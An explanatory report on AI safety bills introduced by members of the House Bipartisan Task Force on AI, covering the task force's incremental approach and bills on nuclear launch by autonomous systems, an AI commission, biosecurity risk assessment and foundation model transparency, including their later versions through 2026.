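# AI safety bills by members of the House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence in the 118th Congress

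## The task force, its members' bills and the meaning of an incremental approach

The House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 24 members of the US House of Representatives, twelve from each party, who spent most of 2024 studying what Congress should do about AI. The task force ended with the delivery of its report on 17 December 2024, which contained 66 key findings and 89 recommendations. Several members had their own AI bills pending at the time, on subjects ranging from nuclear launch by autonomous systems to computing power for university researchers. None became law before the end of the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025).

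### Who sat on the task force and what it could do

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created the task force on 20 February 2024. The Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) announced that its members would represent the main committees with jurisdiction over AI and would write a report containing guiding principles, recommendations and "bipartisan policy proposals". Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, chaired the task force, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a degree in computer science, was co-chair.

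The task force also included Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat who co-chaired the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, an informal group of interested members, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who had gone back to university for a master's degree in machine learning. Every bill discussed here had at least one of these four members as a main sponsor.

The task force could advise the House but could not pass or advance bills. GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* noted at the start that the group's job was to produce a report, not legislation. But Obernolte said in March 2024 that its purpose was "not education", according to MeriTalk, and that he hoped for a framework into which Congress could then fit individual bills. The members met 25 times that year and heard from more than 100 experts.

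### The bills, and how a bill moves through the House

When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to the committee or committees responsible for its subject. The committee's chair decides which bills to take up, and most go no further. For those the chair selects, the committee holds a markup, a session at which its members amend the text and vote on it. A bill the committee approves can go to the full House, but the majority party's leaders control the schedule and don't have to bring it to a vote. If the House passes the bill, the Senate must pass the same text and the president must sign it. A bill that hasn't completed these steps when the two-year Congress ends expires, and a sponsor who still wants it must introduce it again.

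Members of both chambers introduced more than 100 AI bills in the 118th Congress, and most failed, The Hill reported when the task force published its findings. Moving bills from committee to the floor has remained difficult since then. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September 2026 that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

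| Bill | Number | Main sponsors on the task force | Introduced | House committee | Last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act | H.R. 2894 | Lieu, Beyer | 26 April 2023 | Armed Services | Referral to committee |
| National AI Commission Act | H.R. 4223 | Lieu, Eshoo | 20 June 2023 | Science, Space, and Technology | Referral to committee |
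| Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act | H.R. 4704 | Eshoo | July 2023 | Energy and Commerce | Referral to committee |
| CREATE AI Act | H.R. 5077 | Eshoo, Obernolte, Beyer | 28 July 2023 | Science, Space, and Technology | Committee approval at markup, September 2024 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | H.R. 6881 | Beyer, Eshoo | 22 December 2023 | Energy and Commerce | Referral to committee |
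| AI Advancement and Reliability Act * | H.R. 9497 | Obernolte | September 2024 | Science, Space, and Technology | Committee approval at markup, September 2024 |
| AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act * | H.R. 9720 | Obernolte, Beyer | September 2024 | Science, Space, and Technology | Committee approval at markup, September 2024 |

An asterisk marks a bill that its sponsors introduced after 20 February 2024, when the task force already existed.

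The bills' sponsors and the task force's leaders were largely the same people, but the three best-known bills predate the task force and so were not its product. Lieu introduced the nuclear launch bill almost ten months before the task force was formed. The CREATE AI Act, on shared computing for researchers, came nearly seven months before it, and the transparency bill, on disclosure by the developers of large models, sixty days before. All three were pending throughout the task force's existence, so its report could have been a response to them.

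The report could have addressed members' bills more directly. In September 2024, Lieu said at an Axios event (Axios, 2024) that he and his colleagues were still working out which bills and which areas of AI to include. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat on the task force, later told FedScoop (*House AI task force releases final report*) that earlier drafts had done more "singling out individual pieces of legislation". He said the final recommendations mostly flagged issues that Congress might want to take up. The task force endorsed no specific bill, so readers have to infer how a member's bill stood with the report from its principles and its recommendations on the same subject.

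### What "incremental" means

Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024) lists the seven principles around which the task force organised its report. Under these principles, Congress should work out whether an AI issue is new, encourage innovation, guard the public against AI's dangers, help government use the technology, leave regulation to the agencies for each sector, proceed incrementally, and keep humans at the centre of its policy.

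The task force describes its incremental approach on page viii of the report. Because AI changes quickly, the task force thinks it unreasonable to expect Congress to pass a definitive AI law in a single year. It says Congress should instead build AI policy in steps and revise it as the technology changes. Obernolte had said in early December 2024 that it would be foolish to think Congress knew enough to regulate AI completely with one bill, and that the work had to come in "bite-sized pieces" (Nextgov, *Forthcoming House AI report will call for incremental regulation*, 2024). In February 2024, Lieu had described several years of work, with different bills on different topics each year, rather than a "5,000-page bill that's done one time" (Axios, 2024). By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is a single law covering AI across the whole economy.

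Incrementalism, which concerns how much Congress tries to settle at once, is often confused with sectoral regulation, which the task force also favoured. Sectoral regulation leaves AI to the agencies already responsible for medicine, finance and other fields, under their existing powers. At an event covered in the Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025), Obernolte argued for this approach on the grounds that the risk of an AI system depends on its use, so something intolerable in a medical device might be harmless in a video game. A single permanent statute giving every agency all the AI powers it will ever have would be sectoral but not incremental.

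Lieu once proposed the opposite combination, an incremental approach to regulation that is not sectoral. Lieu (2023), in *I’m a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out*, called for a dedicated federal agency for AI, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. He conceded that Congress would never go from almost no regulation to a whole agency in one move, so the effort "needs to proceed in steps".

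An incremental law can be as strict as Congress likes. Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action* described the report as favouring a light-touch approach, and many of the report's recommendations fit that description. But a flat ban on letting an AI system launch a nuclear weapon is incremental because it covers only one act, and it is about as strict as law gets. Lieu told TIME in 2023 that being in the early stages "doesn't mean we can't legislate on certain discrete problems". A weak law, on the other hand, may not be incremental. If Congress asked developers for a voluntary safety statement and permanently barred every further state or federal rule, the burden on companies would be tiny, but Congress would be treating the whole subject as settled.

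The task force thought it unreasonable to expect a final law soon, but the same Fox News headline extended that judgment to any immediate action, turning the principle into a case for delay. Obernolte's own statements run counter to that reading. In February 2024, he told Axios that the work would take "years and years" but that Congress had to get started and was already behind.

### The case against it, and the co-chairs' answer

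The strongest published criticism of the incremental approach is that people may be harmed between one step and the next. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) contains fifteen responses collected in the days after the report was published. In one, Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the approach "ex-post", meaning that regulators act after the harm. She argued that serious and preventable harms would continue without early requirements for transparency and for safety in design. Congress had waited in the same way when social media arrived, and she thought the results were plain to see. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute complained that the task force had described many harms but offered few meaningful policies against them.

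An older objection comes from Lieu himself. In the 2023 article, he recalled that he and his staff had needed more than two years to write a bill on police use of facial recognition, just one application of AI, and still had to build support for it. He concluded that regulating each use by its own law would be "virtually impossible" for Congress. This is a serious problem for a bill-by-bill approach. The task force's main answer was the sectoral principle, which holds that Congress needs fewer separate laws if existing agencies handle the detail.

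The co-chairs defended the incremental approach mainly by pointing to how much was still unknown. Lieu said "We don't know what we don't know" in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, and called the report only the first step. Obernolte said that AI in America was "already largely regulated", since existing law on medical devices or lending still applies when a company uses software, and that Congress should aim at harmful outcomes without trying to define exactly what AI is. Outside supporters agreed, including Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, who praised the task force for closing gaps within sectors and avoiding one broad federal rule.

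Events soon gave the argument from ignorance some support. Six months after the report, Lieu (2025) wrote that the task force had not discussed general-purpose AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, because "they weren't really a thing yet". A comprehensive law from December 2024 would probably have missed them too. But this defence does not fully answer Fazlullah. She accepted that no single law could foresee everything, and she asked for a minimum national standard that Congress would keep adapting, which could itself be a first step. Her main disagreement with the task force was over whether the early steps should bind developers before harm occurs.

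The defence of an incremental approach also depends on Congress taking the later steps. On the day the report was published, Obernolte told NOTUS, in *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*, that it would be effective only if future Congresses acted on some of it. He and other members hoped that House leaders would turn the task force into a permanent select committee to advance the work. In July 2026 Lieu said that he could not name a single law with AI guardrails passed that term by the House Republican leadership, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026). His remark was partisan and overstated, since the Take It Down Act of 2025 covers AI-made intimate images. Still, McDaniel (2026), in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*, reported that the House left Washington that September until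 after the midterm elections without acting on growing calls for AI legislation. The critics have so far had the stronger argument about the danger of waiting, but nothing in the House's record suggests that one large bill would have passed any sooner.

### Four questions to ask of a bill

The seven principles are too general to apply directly, since almost any sponsor can claim to promote innovation or keep humans at the centre. But the principles on incremental steps, sectoral structure and whether an issue is new do distinguish one bill from another. Each of these three leads to a question to ask about a bill, and the recommendations add a fourth.

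1. Is the bill a limited step that is open to revision?
2. Does it work through a body already responsible for the field?
3. Does it fill a gap that existing law leaves?
4. Did the task force recommend legislation on the matter, or only study and oversight?

This test is drawn from the report's principles. The task force did not formulate it or apply it to any bill.

Because Congress can amend any statute, "open to revision" here means that a law has an expiry date, a required review, or a rule that an agency can update without a new law. The task force's members said at their press conference that they opposed universal bureaucracies and licensing regimes, according to Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report*. A new regulator for all AI would clearly fail the test on responsible bodies, but a new office inside an existing agency is harder to classify.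 A practice that rests only on an administration's policy counts as a gap here, because the next administration can drop it.

The task force was much firmer on some subjects than on others. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) goes through the report chapter by chapter. The task force advised Congress to pursue data privacy legislation that applies to all technologies alike, but it asked for a study of whether federal law should override state AI laws. It prioritized congressional oversight of military AI, and it refrained from proposing legislation on intellectual property because so many lawsuits were pending. A bill can therefore fit the task force's principles well and still go further than the task force recommended on its subject.

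### An early trial: the National AI Commission Act

The sponsors of Lieu's commission bill wanted Congress to study AI before regulating it. Lieu introduced the bill on 20 June 2023 with Eshoo and Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican who did not later join the task force. In *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2023), Lieu said members of Congress had to be "humble" about how little they knew. He made a similar argument for the task force's report eighteen months later.

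The *National AI Commission Act* (2023) provides for 20 commissioners, ten from each party. The president would appoint eight, four of them from lists drawn up by the opposing party's House and Senate leaders, and each of the four party leaders in Congress would appoint three. Commissioners would need a background in computer science, civil society, industry and workforce, or government, and no single background could account for a majority.

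The commission would issue three reports. The first, an interim report due six months after the last appointment, would include proposals for any urgent regulatory or enforcement action. The second, six months later, would recommend a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework", and the third, a year after that, would make corrections in light of new developments. The sponsors also specified that Congress could pass AI laws without waiting for the reports.

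The bill fits an incremental approach in that it sets a date in advance for reconsideration, but its goal fits less well. The commission was to work towards a binding scheme that sorted AI applications by level of risk, much as the EU's AI Act does, and to consider whether the government needed a structure to oversee powerful general-purpose systems. The task force considered a similar question in 2024 and preferred existing regulators and piecemeal law. The commission would itself have been a new body, though a temporary one without regulatory powers, and it was meant to fill a gap in knowledge more than a gap in law. The closest of the task force's own recommendations is the study of state and federal AI laws, which is far narrower.

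If Congress had enacted the bill on the day Lieu introduced it and everyone had met the deadlines, the commission's framework would have been ready by early August 2024, four months before the task force reported. Six Democrats and five Republicans eventually sponsored the bill. The Science Committee received it the day Lieu introduced it, and LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) records no later action.

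## Human control over nuclear launch, and AI-related biological threats

The nuclear launch bill, H.R. 2894, would have made an existing Pentagon policy, that humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons, a condition on federal spending. Lieu introduced it with Beyer and Ken Buck, the Colorado Republican who also backed Lieu's commission bill. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the companion bill, S. 1394, on 1 May 2023. Elizabeth Warren, Jeff Merkley and Bernie Sanders joined him, according to the U.S. Senate's text of the act (2023).

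### What the bill would have banned

Most of the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) has no binding force. Section 2 gives the sponsors' reasons in nine findings. These cite the Pentagon's own rules, the millions of deaths that a large nuclear war would cause, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress. The commission had recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Section 3 is a "sense of Congress", a formal statement of opinion, and includes the view that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

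Section 4, the operative part, would bar the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch, with an autonomous weapons system that lacks meaningful human control.

A ban on spending binds the executive because the Constitution allows the government to spend only what Congress has appropriated. Almost anything the military does costs money, if only for salaries and electricity, so withholding funds for a purpose comes close to outlawing it. Under the Antideficiency Act, officials who spend money that Congress has not made available risk dismissal and, for deliberate violations, prosecution. Lawyers and budget officers would enforce the ban long before a crisis by refusing to approve the operation of such a system, since nobody could go to court in the minutes before a launch.

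The words "for any fiscal year" make the ban permanent, whereas many spending limits expire with the annual budget. But the ban covers only money spent "to use" such a system, so the department could apparently still pay to develop one. The bill also has no reporting requirement, certification or penalty of its own, which leaves enforcement to general spending law.

### Can an autonomous weapon be under human control?

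The bill takes its definition of an autonomous weapons system from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal rule on autonomy in weapons. Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" after someone has switched it on, with no operator stepping in again. The bill refers to the directive as it stands on the day of enactment, so the department could not narrow the ban later by rewriting its own definition. The bill defines meaningful human control as human control of "the selection and engagement of targets" and of "the time, location, and manner of use".

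The two definitions seem to conflict. If a machine selects and engages targets without an operator, then no human controls the selection and engagement, and no autonomous weapons system could meet the bill's standard. The qualifier "not subject to meaningful human control" would then exclude nothing, and courts usually avoid readings that leave some of a statute's words with no effect.

The word "can" in the directive's definition offers a way to resolve this problem. The definition depends on what a system is able to do, while the bill's standard depends on how people run it. For example, a missile battery with automatic and manual modes is an autonomous weapons system in either mode because it can always work alone. But in manual mode, an officer chooses each target and when to fire. On this reading, the bill permits the manual mode and bans the automatic one.

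Someone could also argue that humans exercise control in advance, by choosing the targets and firing conditions before switching the system on. That reading would permit a computer that retaliates by itself, the clearest example of what the sponsors wanted to stop. A system that fires unless an officer vetoes it is harder to classify. It still fits the directive's definition, but the sponsors did not explain whether a chance to object counts as control. The reading based on "can" is the most convincing of these because it gives the qualifier a meaning without defeating the ban.

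### Three standards for the human role

The directive and the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, each describe the human role differently from the bill. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In the posture review, which the sponsors quote in their findings, the Pentagon promises to keep a human "in the loop".

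| Standard | Source | What it covers | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Directive 3000.09 | Use of force with autonomous weapons | The Defense Department |
| A human in the loop | 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | The administration |
| Meaningful human control | H.R. 2894, section 4 | Nuclear launch and targeting by autonomous weapons systems | Congress |

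The posture review covers the warnings and analysis that reach a president before the decision, as well as the steps that carry it out, while Section 4 covers only launch and targeting. The biggest difference in scope comes from the word "informing" in the posture review, which brings in the warnings and analysis.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a computer detects nuclear explosions on American soil, cannot reach the country's leaders, and fires missiles at targets that planners chose years earlier. Section 4 should stop this, because the computer decides when to fire and no human controls the timing. For the same reason, a government lawyer's argument that the system is not autonomous under the directive because planners selected the targets would be weak, but the sponsors could have prevented it with a definition written for nuclear weapons. The posture review rules out the system more simply,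 because it requires a human in the loop and there is none when the missiles are fired.

The ban on targeting matters when a president orders a strike and software then changes the targets, perhaps because the enemy has moved its mobile launchers. This does not conflict with the sense of Congress, because AI has not made the decision to launch. Section 4 still forbids it, because no human controls the selection of the new targets. The wording is less clear if the software redirects a missile already in flight, because the ban covers targeting "for the purposes of launching" a weapon and the missile has already been launched.

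The bill would not prevent a strike based on a false alarm from an AI warning system. If the president believed the alarm and ordered a strike, a human would still have chosen the targets, the time and the manner of use, and a warning network is not a weapons system. The posture review is stricter because it requires a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president, which include warnings. This guarantees only that a person takes part, and an officer who has come to trust the system may pass the error on.

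The bill also does not cover an AI that recommends a strike which a human approves within seconds. The approval counts as further intervention by an operator, so the system falls outside the directive's definition. The sponsors set no minimum for how much time or evidence the person must have, and such a system also keeps a human in the loop, as the posture review calls for. The directive's vague standard is the most useful one here because a critic can argue that a few seconds do not allow an appropriate level of judgment, although the department decides what level is appropriate.

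Section 4 therefore strongly guards against an AI system launching nuclear weapons on its own, but does almost nothing to stop one from misleading or rushing the person who decides whether to launch.

### Was a law needed?

The main objection to the bill was that the Pentagon already forbade such launches. Lieu also proposed requiring human control in an amendment to the 2023 defence bill. Senior military leaders said they already followed this principle, according to Kasperowicz's *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill*.

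The sponsors replied that an administration can change its policy without asking Congress. A new posture review can drop the promise of a human in the loop, but repealing a statute takes a vote in both chambers. This is a good argument for the actions that section 4 covers. But ExecutiveGov (2023) overstated the bill's effect by describing it as codifying the posture review. The bill would have left the part of the review about informing the president as a policy that any administration could withdraw.

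On page 53 of its report, the task force supported the Defense Department's policy of meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and asked Congress to oversee that policy rather than pass a statute.

Oversight can catch problems that a definition misses. A committee could ask, for example, how long officers have to review an AI recommendation or how often a warning system has been wrong. But oversight does not let Congress keep a policy in place if the administration decides to abandon it. On the four questions set out earlier, the bill is narrow, works through an existing department and fills a gap, but it has no expiry or review date and goes further than the task force recommended.

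### From the 2023 bill to the defence acts

The bill did not advance in either chamber. AIP's page on the act (2023) lists 25 cosponsors, five of them Republicans, and no action after its introduction. Referral to the Armed Services Committee was the last step in the Senate (ProPublica, 2023). No member appears to have reintroduced the bill under the same name. The idea became part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes this act as one of the few bills that Congress must pass each year.

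President Biden signed the act for fiscal year 2025 on 23 December 2024, six days after the task force published its report. The act's section on AI and nuclear deterrence, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when the military carries out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The policy also covers how weapons function and the checks that an order really comes from the command authorities. Lieu's bill did not address the danger that AI could compromise either.

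Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, overstated it in two ways in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* (Encode). It called the provision the first US policy on AI in nuclear command, but the posture review came two years earlier. It also said that the provision kept final authorization under human control, but section 1638 is worded only as what "should not" happen and does not ban spending. Still, an administration cannot withdraw section 1638 alone, as it could the posture review. Like section 4, the provision covers the execution of a president's decision but not the information behind it. Encode read it as allowing AI in early warning, where a false alarm would begin.

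Basumallik and colleagues report that the 2026 act contained nearly two dozen AI provisions. One of the most notable provided for a committee of senior Pentagon officials to develop policy on advanced AI.

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 act that would ban the use of AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association traced this idea to the 2023 bill by Markey, Lieu, Beyer and Buck. The ban's wording largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

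The draft's ban does not depend on whether a system is under meaningful human control, so it avoids the puzzle in Lieu's bill. It is weaker on targeting, however. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had proposed a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, but the committee left it out. Software that changed the targets after a president's order would not break the draft's nuclear ban, though it would have to satisfy the general rules for autonomous systems. Those rules include supervision by human operators, a means of stopping the system, and records of how it selected its targets. They partly clarify the directive's phrase about human judgment, which the committee also wants to write into law.

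Enforcement would depend partly on the Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request for that year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

Other senators have proposed different wording. Elissa Slotkin's S. 4113 would bar the department from using AI to "execute" a nuclear launch or detonation, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. A Gillibrand bill published by the U.S. Senate (2026) would treat AI uses in nuclear command, control and communications as "high-consequence" applications. That category is broad enough to cover warning systems and advice to commanders, the two weak points of the 2023 bill.

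None of this language was law by mid-October 2026. The full House had passed its version of the defence act and the Senate committee had approved its own, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong limits on military AI in the final act, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

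### An assessment instead of a ban

Eshoo's biosecurity bill, H.R. 4704, would have required the government to study the biological and chemical risks of AI, but would not have prohibited anything. She introduced it on 18 July 2023, with Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, among the other sponsors. The *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (AGORA) would have required the federal health official in charge of emergency preparedness to assess whether AI could help someone, intentionally or not, develop new pathogens, biological weapons or chemical weapons. The bill mentions open-source models and large language models as examples.

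The bill requires the official to carry out assessments and related initiatives, but monitoring catastrophic biological risks and putting a summary in the National Health Security Strategy are optional. The bill sets no deadline and gives the official no right to test a company's model. If an assessment found that a model gave real help to someone building a weapon, the official would have no new power over the model's developer.

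Congress has good reasons to treat the two subjects differently. The government controls its own nuclear weapons and can define a launch precisely, so Congress can forbid one way of carrying it out with few drawbacks. Biological risk from AI involves private developers and users, and the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. Congress would first need to know how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

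The task force reached a similar view in its chapter on open and closed AI systems (pages 155 to 161), where it recommended evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Eshoo's bill leaves out radiological and nuclear threats, but it fits that recommendation much better than Lieu's bill fits the one on autonomous weapons. The House sent Eshoo's bill to the Subcommittee on Health three days after its introduction, and it got no further, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023). Members have since proposed other assessments, including a House bill of July 2026 that would create a programme for evaluating advanced AI and nuclear risks at the agency that maintains the country's warheads, according to AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026).

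The White House has moved faster than Congress on biological threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a July 2026 policy against high-risk life sciences research. The policy covers work to create a dangerous agent designed on a computer, but generally does not cover purely computational research. A second policy, released on 5 November 2026, requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must check their customers and the sequences they order. Like Lieu's bill, this policy works through federal funding, so its purchasing rule does not apply to laboratories that receive none. The duties fall mainly on suppliers and buyers of DNA, not on AI developers.

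## Mandatory and voluntary disclosure about AI systems

H.R. 6881, the transparency bill that Beyer introduced with Eshoo, would have required developers of foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to release some information. Developers train these models on broad data, and people can use them for many tasks. Eshoo's biosecurity bill, by contrast, would not have given officials a right to information from AI developers. Task force members also sponsored a bill on labels for AI-made images and audio, and another on voluntary reports of AI security flaws and accidents.

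### How the transparency bill would have worked

The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2023) would give the FTC, the federal consumer protection and competition agency, nine months to write the detailed rules. The FTC would have to consult NIST, the White House science office, the Register of Copyrights and others, including AI companies, academics and civil rights advocates. The rules would apply 90 days after the FTC issued them.

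If the bill had become law on 1 January 2025, the FTC would have had to issue its rules by 1 October 2025, and companies would have had to comply by 30 December at the latest. The FTC would have had to report to Congress on the rules by 1 January 2027 and review them by 1 October 2027, then at least once a year after that. Nine months is a short time to publish a proposal, collect comments and issue a final rule, but the bill would have exempted the FTC from the slower procedure it normally has to follow for consumer protection rules.

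The FTC would decide what information a company must send to the agency and what it must make public. The company would post the public information on its own website, and the FTC would post much the same information on a central site in a machine-readable format so that researchers could compare many models at once. The sponsors did not specify which kinds of information should go only to the FTC.

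The bill treats a violation of these rules as a violation of an FTC rule on unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC could therefore ask a court for civil penalties, which now exceed $50,000 per violation, against a company that knowingly breaks them. Without such a rule, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act. The bill also covers non-profit organisations, which are normally outside the FTC's authority, so a developer could not avoid the rules by organising as a non-profit.

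The bill is much less definite about what companies would have to disclose. The rules must deal with training data, documentation, the model's operations and the data it collects while people use it. Beyond that, the FTC only has to "consider" requiring information such as:

- the sources, size and composition of the training data, and how the developer filtered and labelled it
- the model's intended purposes, limitations and risks
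- the developer's efforts to follow NIST's framework for managing AI risks
- test results, including the model's precautions on subjects such as medicine, chemical synthesis, cybersecurity, elections and hiring
- the computing power used to train and run the model

The sponsors set a process and a timetable but left most of the substance to the FTC, which could consider every item and require very few. One commission might ask for a paragraph about training data and another for a list of every website the developer had copied, and both rules could satisfy the bill.

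### Which companies and models it covered

The bill applies to a "covered entity", meaning a provider whose foundation model generates more than 100,000 outputs a month or has more than 30,000 monthly users. Both counts include use through another company's product. In practice, the first threshold is much easier to cross. A service with 1,000 users crosses it if each makes four requests a day. The FTC could change either number by regulation.

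The definition of a foundation model is harder to meet. Such a model generally has at least a billion parameters, the numerical values it learns in training. It must also show "high levels of performance at tasks that could pose a serious risk" to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. For example, a model capable of giving serious help with a cyberattack counts even if its safeguards make it refuse. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two months before the bill, contained nearly the same test, but for models with at least tens of billions of parameters.

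A small firm might run a cooking assistant with 40,000 monthly users on an open model, one that anyone can download and adapt, with three billion parameters. Both numbers are above the bill's thresholds, so whether the bill covers the firm depends on the risk condition. If nobody could easily turn the model into a capable assistant for a dangerous task such as making weapons, it would not be a foundation model under the bill and the firm would have nothing to disclose. But open models are easy to modify, and the sponsors did not define "easily" or "high levels of performance". A cautious firm might need to pay for tests to learn whether the law applied to it. If it did, the firm might have to describe training data it had never seen, because another company had trained the model. The FTC would have to consider special provisions for open and adapted models, but it could decide against them.

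A leading developer's chatbot is much easier to classify. It has far more than 30,000 users, and its refusals would not take it outside the definition. The developer could only argue that its best model was not good at anything dangerous, even after modification.

The sponsors wanted to help artists and borrowers, but the bill's definition, particularly its risk condition, is better suited to preventing catastrophes. The sponsors' findings cite three copyright lawsuits and warn of inaccurate or biased results in facial recognition, health, lending and housing. Two of the lawsuits are against Stability AI, a company known for its image generator. An image generator may have copied millions of artists' works but be of no use to someone planning an attack, in which case its developer would not have to disclose anything. A specialised system for approving loans would probably fall outside the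 bill too, because it has only one use.

### The 2026 version

Beyer introduced a new version, H.R. 8094, on 26 March 2026. His main partners were Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who had also sat on the task force. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the FTC in charge but gives it much less choice about what must be disclosed.

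| | H.R. 6881 (2023) | H.R. 8094 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for FTC rules | Nine months | One year |
| Listed information | FTC must consider it | FTC must include it |
| Threshold for users | Over 30,000 a month | Over 10 million a month |
| Other usage threshold | Over 100,000 outputs a month | Over 10 million downloads a month |
| Threshold for training | None | Over 10^26 computing operations |
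| Dangerous capabilities | Necessary for coverage | Enough for coverage |
| Open-source models | FTC must consider special provisions | Exempt if "fully open-source" |
| Money for the FTC | $10 million at first, then $3 million a year | None specified |

The FTC would still choose which information became public, but its rules would have to cover test results, computing power and a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training data sources. The sponsors added items such as the model's knowledge cutoff date and the developer's procedures for monitoring harmful incidents, and dropped others, such as how the developer labelled its data. They also removed the findings on copyright, the duty to consult the Register of Copyrights, and the reference to information that would help copyright owners enforce their rights.

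The biggest change in scope is that a provider now has to meet only one of four conditions to be covered: dangerous capabilities, users, downloads or computing power. An image generator with 20 million users would fall under the bill even if it posed no threat to security. The risk condition is also broader, because it now includes consumer protection and civil rights and requires only a "significant" risk, where the 2023 bill required a "serious" one.

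The 2026 bill could cover small companies that the 2023 bill would probably have excluded for having too few users. The new user threshold is more than 300 times higher, and the sponsors promise in *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) to protect small deployers and researchers. But the risk condition has no minimum size, so a firm with 500 users could fall under the bill if someone could easily modify the firm's model to be good at, for example, defrauding consumers.

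The bill would give small firms a template, meetings with an FTC expert and three months without penalties. A firm that adapts another company's model could link to that company's disclosures and report only its own significant changes, if the original developer had complied.

The exemption for "fully open-source" models may matter most in practice, and the bill doesn't define the term. Many developers let anyone download a model but keep the training data private. If those models are exempt, the public would learn nothing about their data under the bill. The download threshold suggests a narrower reading, because most models that people download are open only in this limited sense, and the threshold would have very little effect if the exemption covered them all. If "fully" instead means that the developer has released the data and code too, the exemption would keep little information from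 the public.

Another Republican, Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, cosponsored the bill on 2 April. The bill was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*.

### The arguments over a mandate

Cost is the most obvious objection, but it is weakest for large developers, many of which already publish documents about their models. The 2026 bill would require the FTC to offer a way to comply through those documents. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Bloomberg Government that the bill would help standardise the practice of publishing them. Small firms have a stronger objection because they might have to pay for legal advice and testing before they knew whether they had any duties.

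Companies also worry about trade secrets. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), Beyer said he did not want developers to give away "their secret sauce, their algorithm, their math". The bill protects trade secrets less than his remark suggests. A company may redact information for security, public safety or compliance with federal law, and must justify each omission, but the bill does not list trade secrets as a reason. A developer's main protection is that the bill mostly requires summaries and broad descriptions, though a developer may regard even its choice of data sources as a secret.

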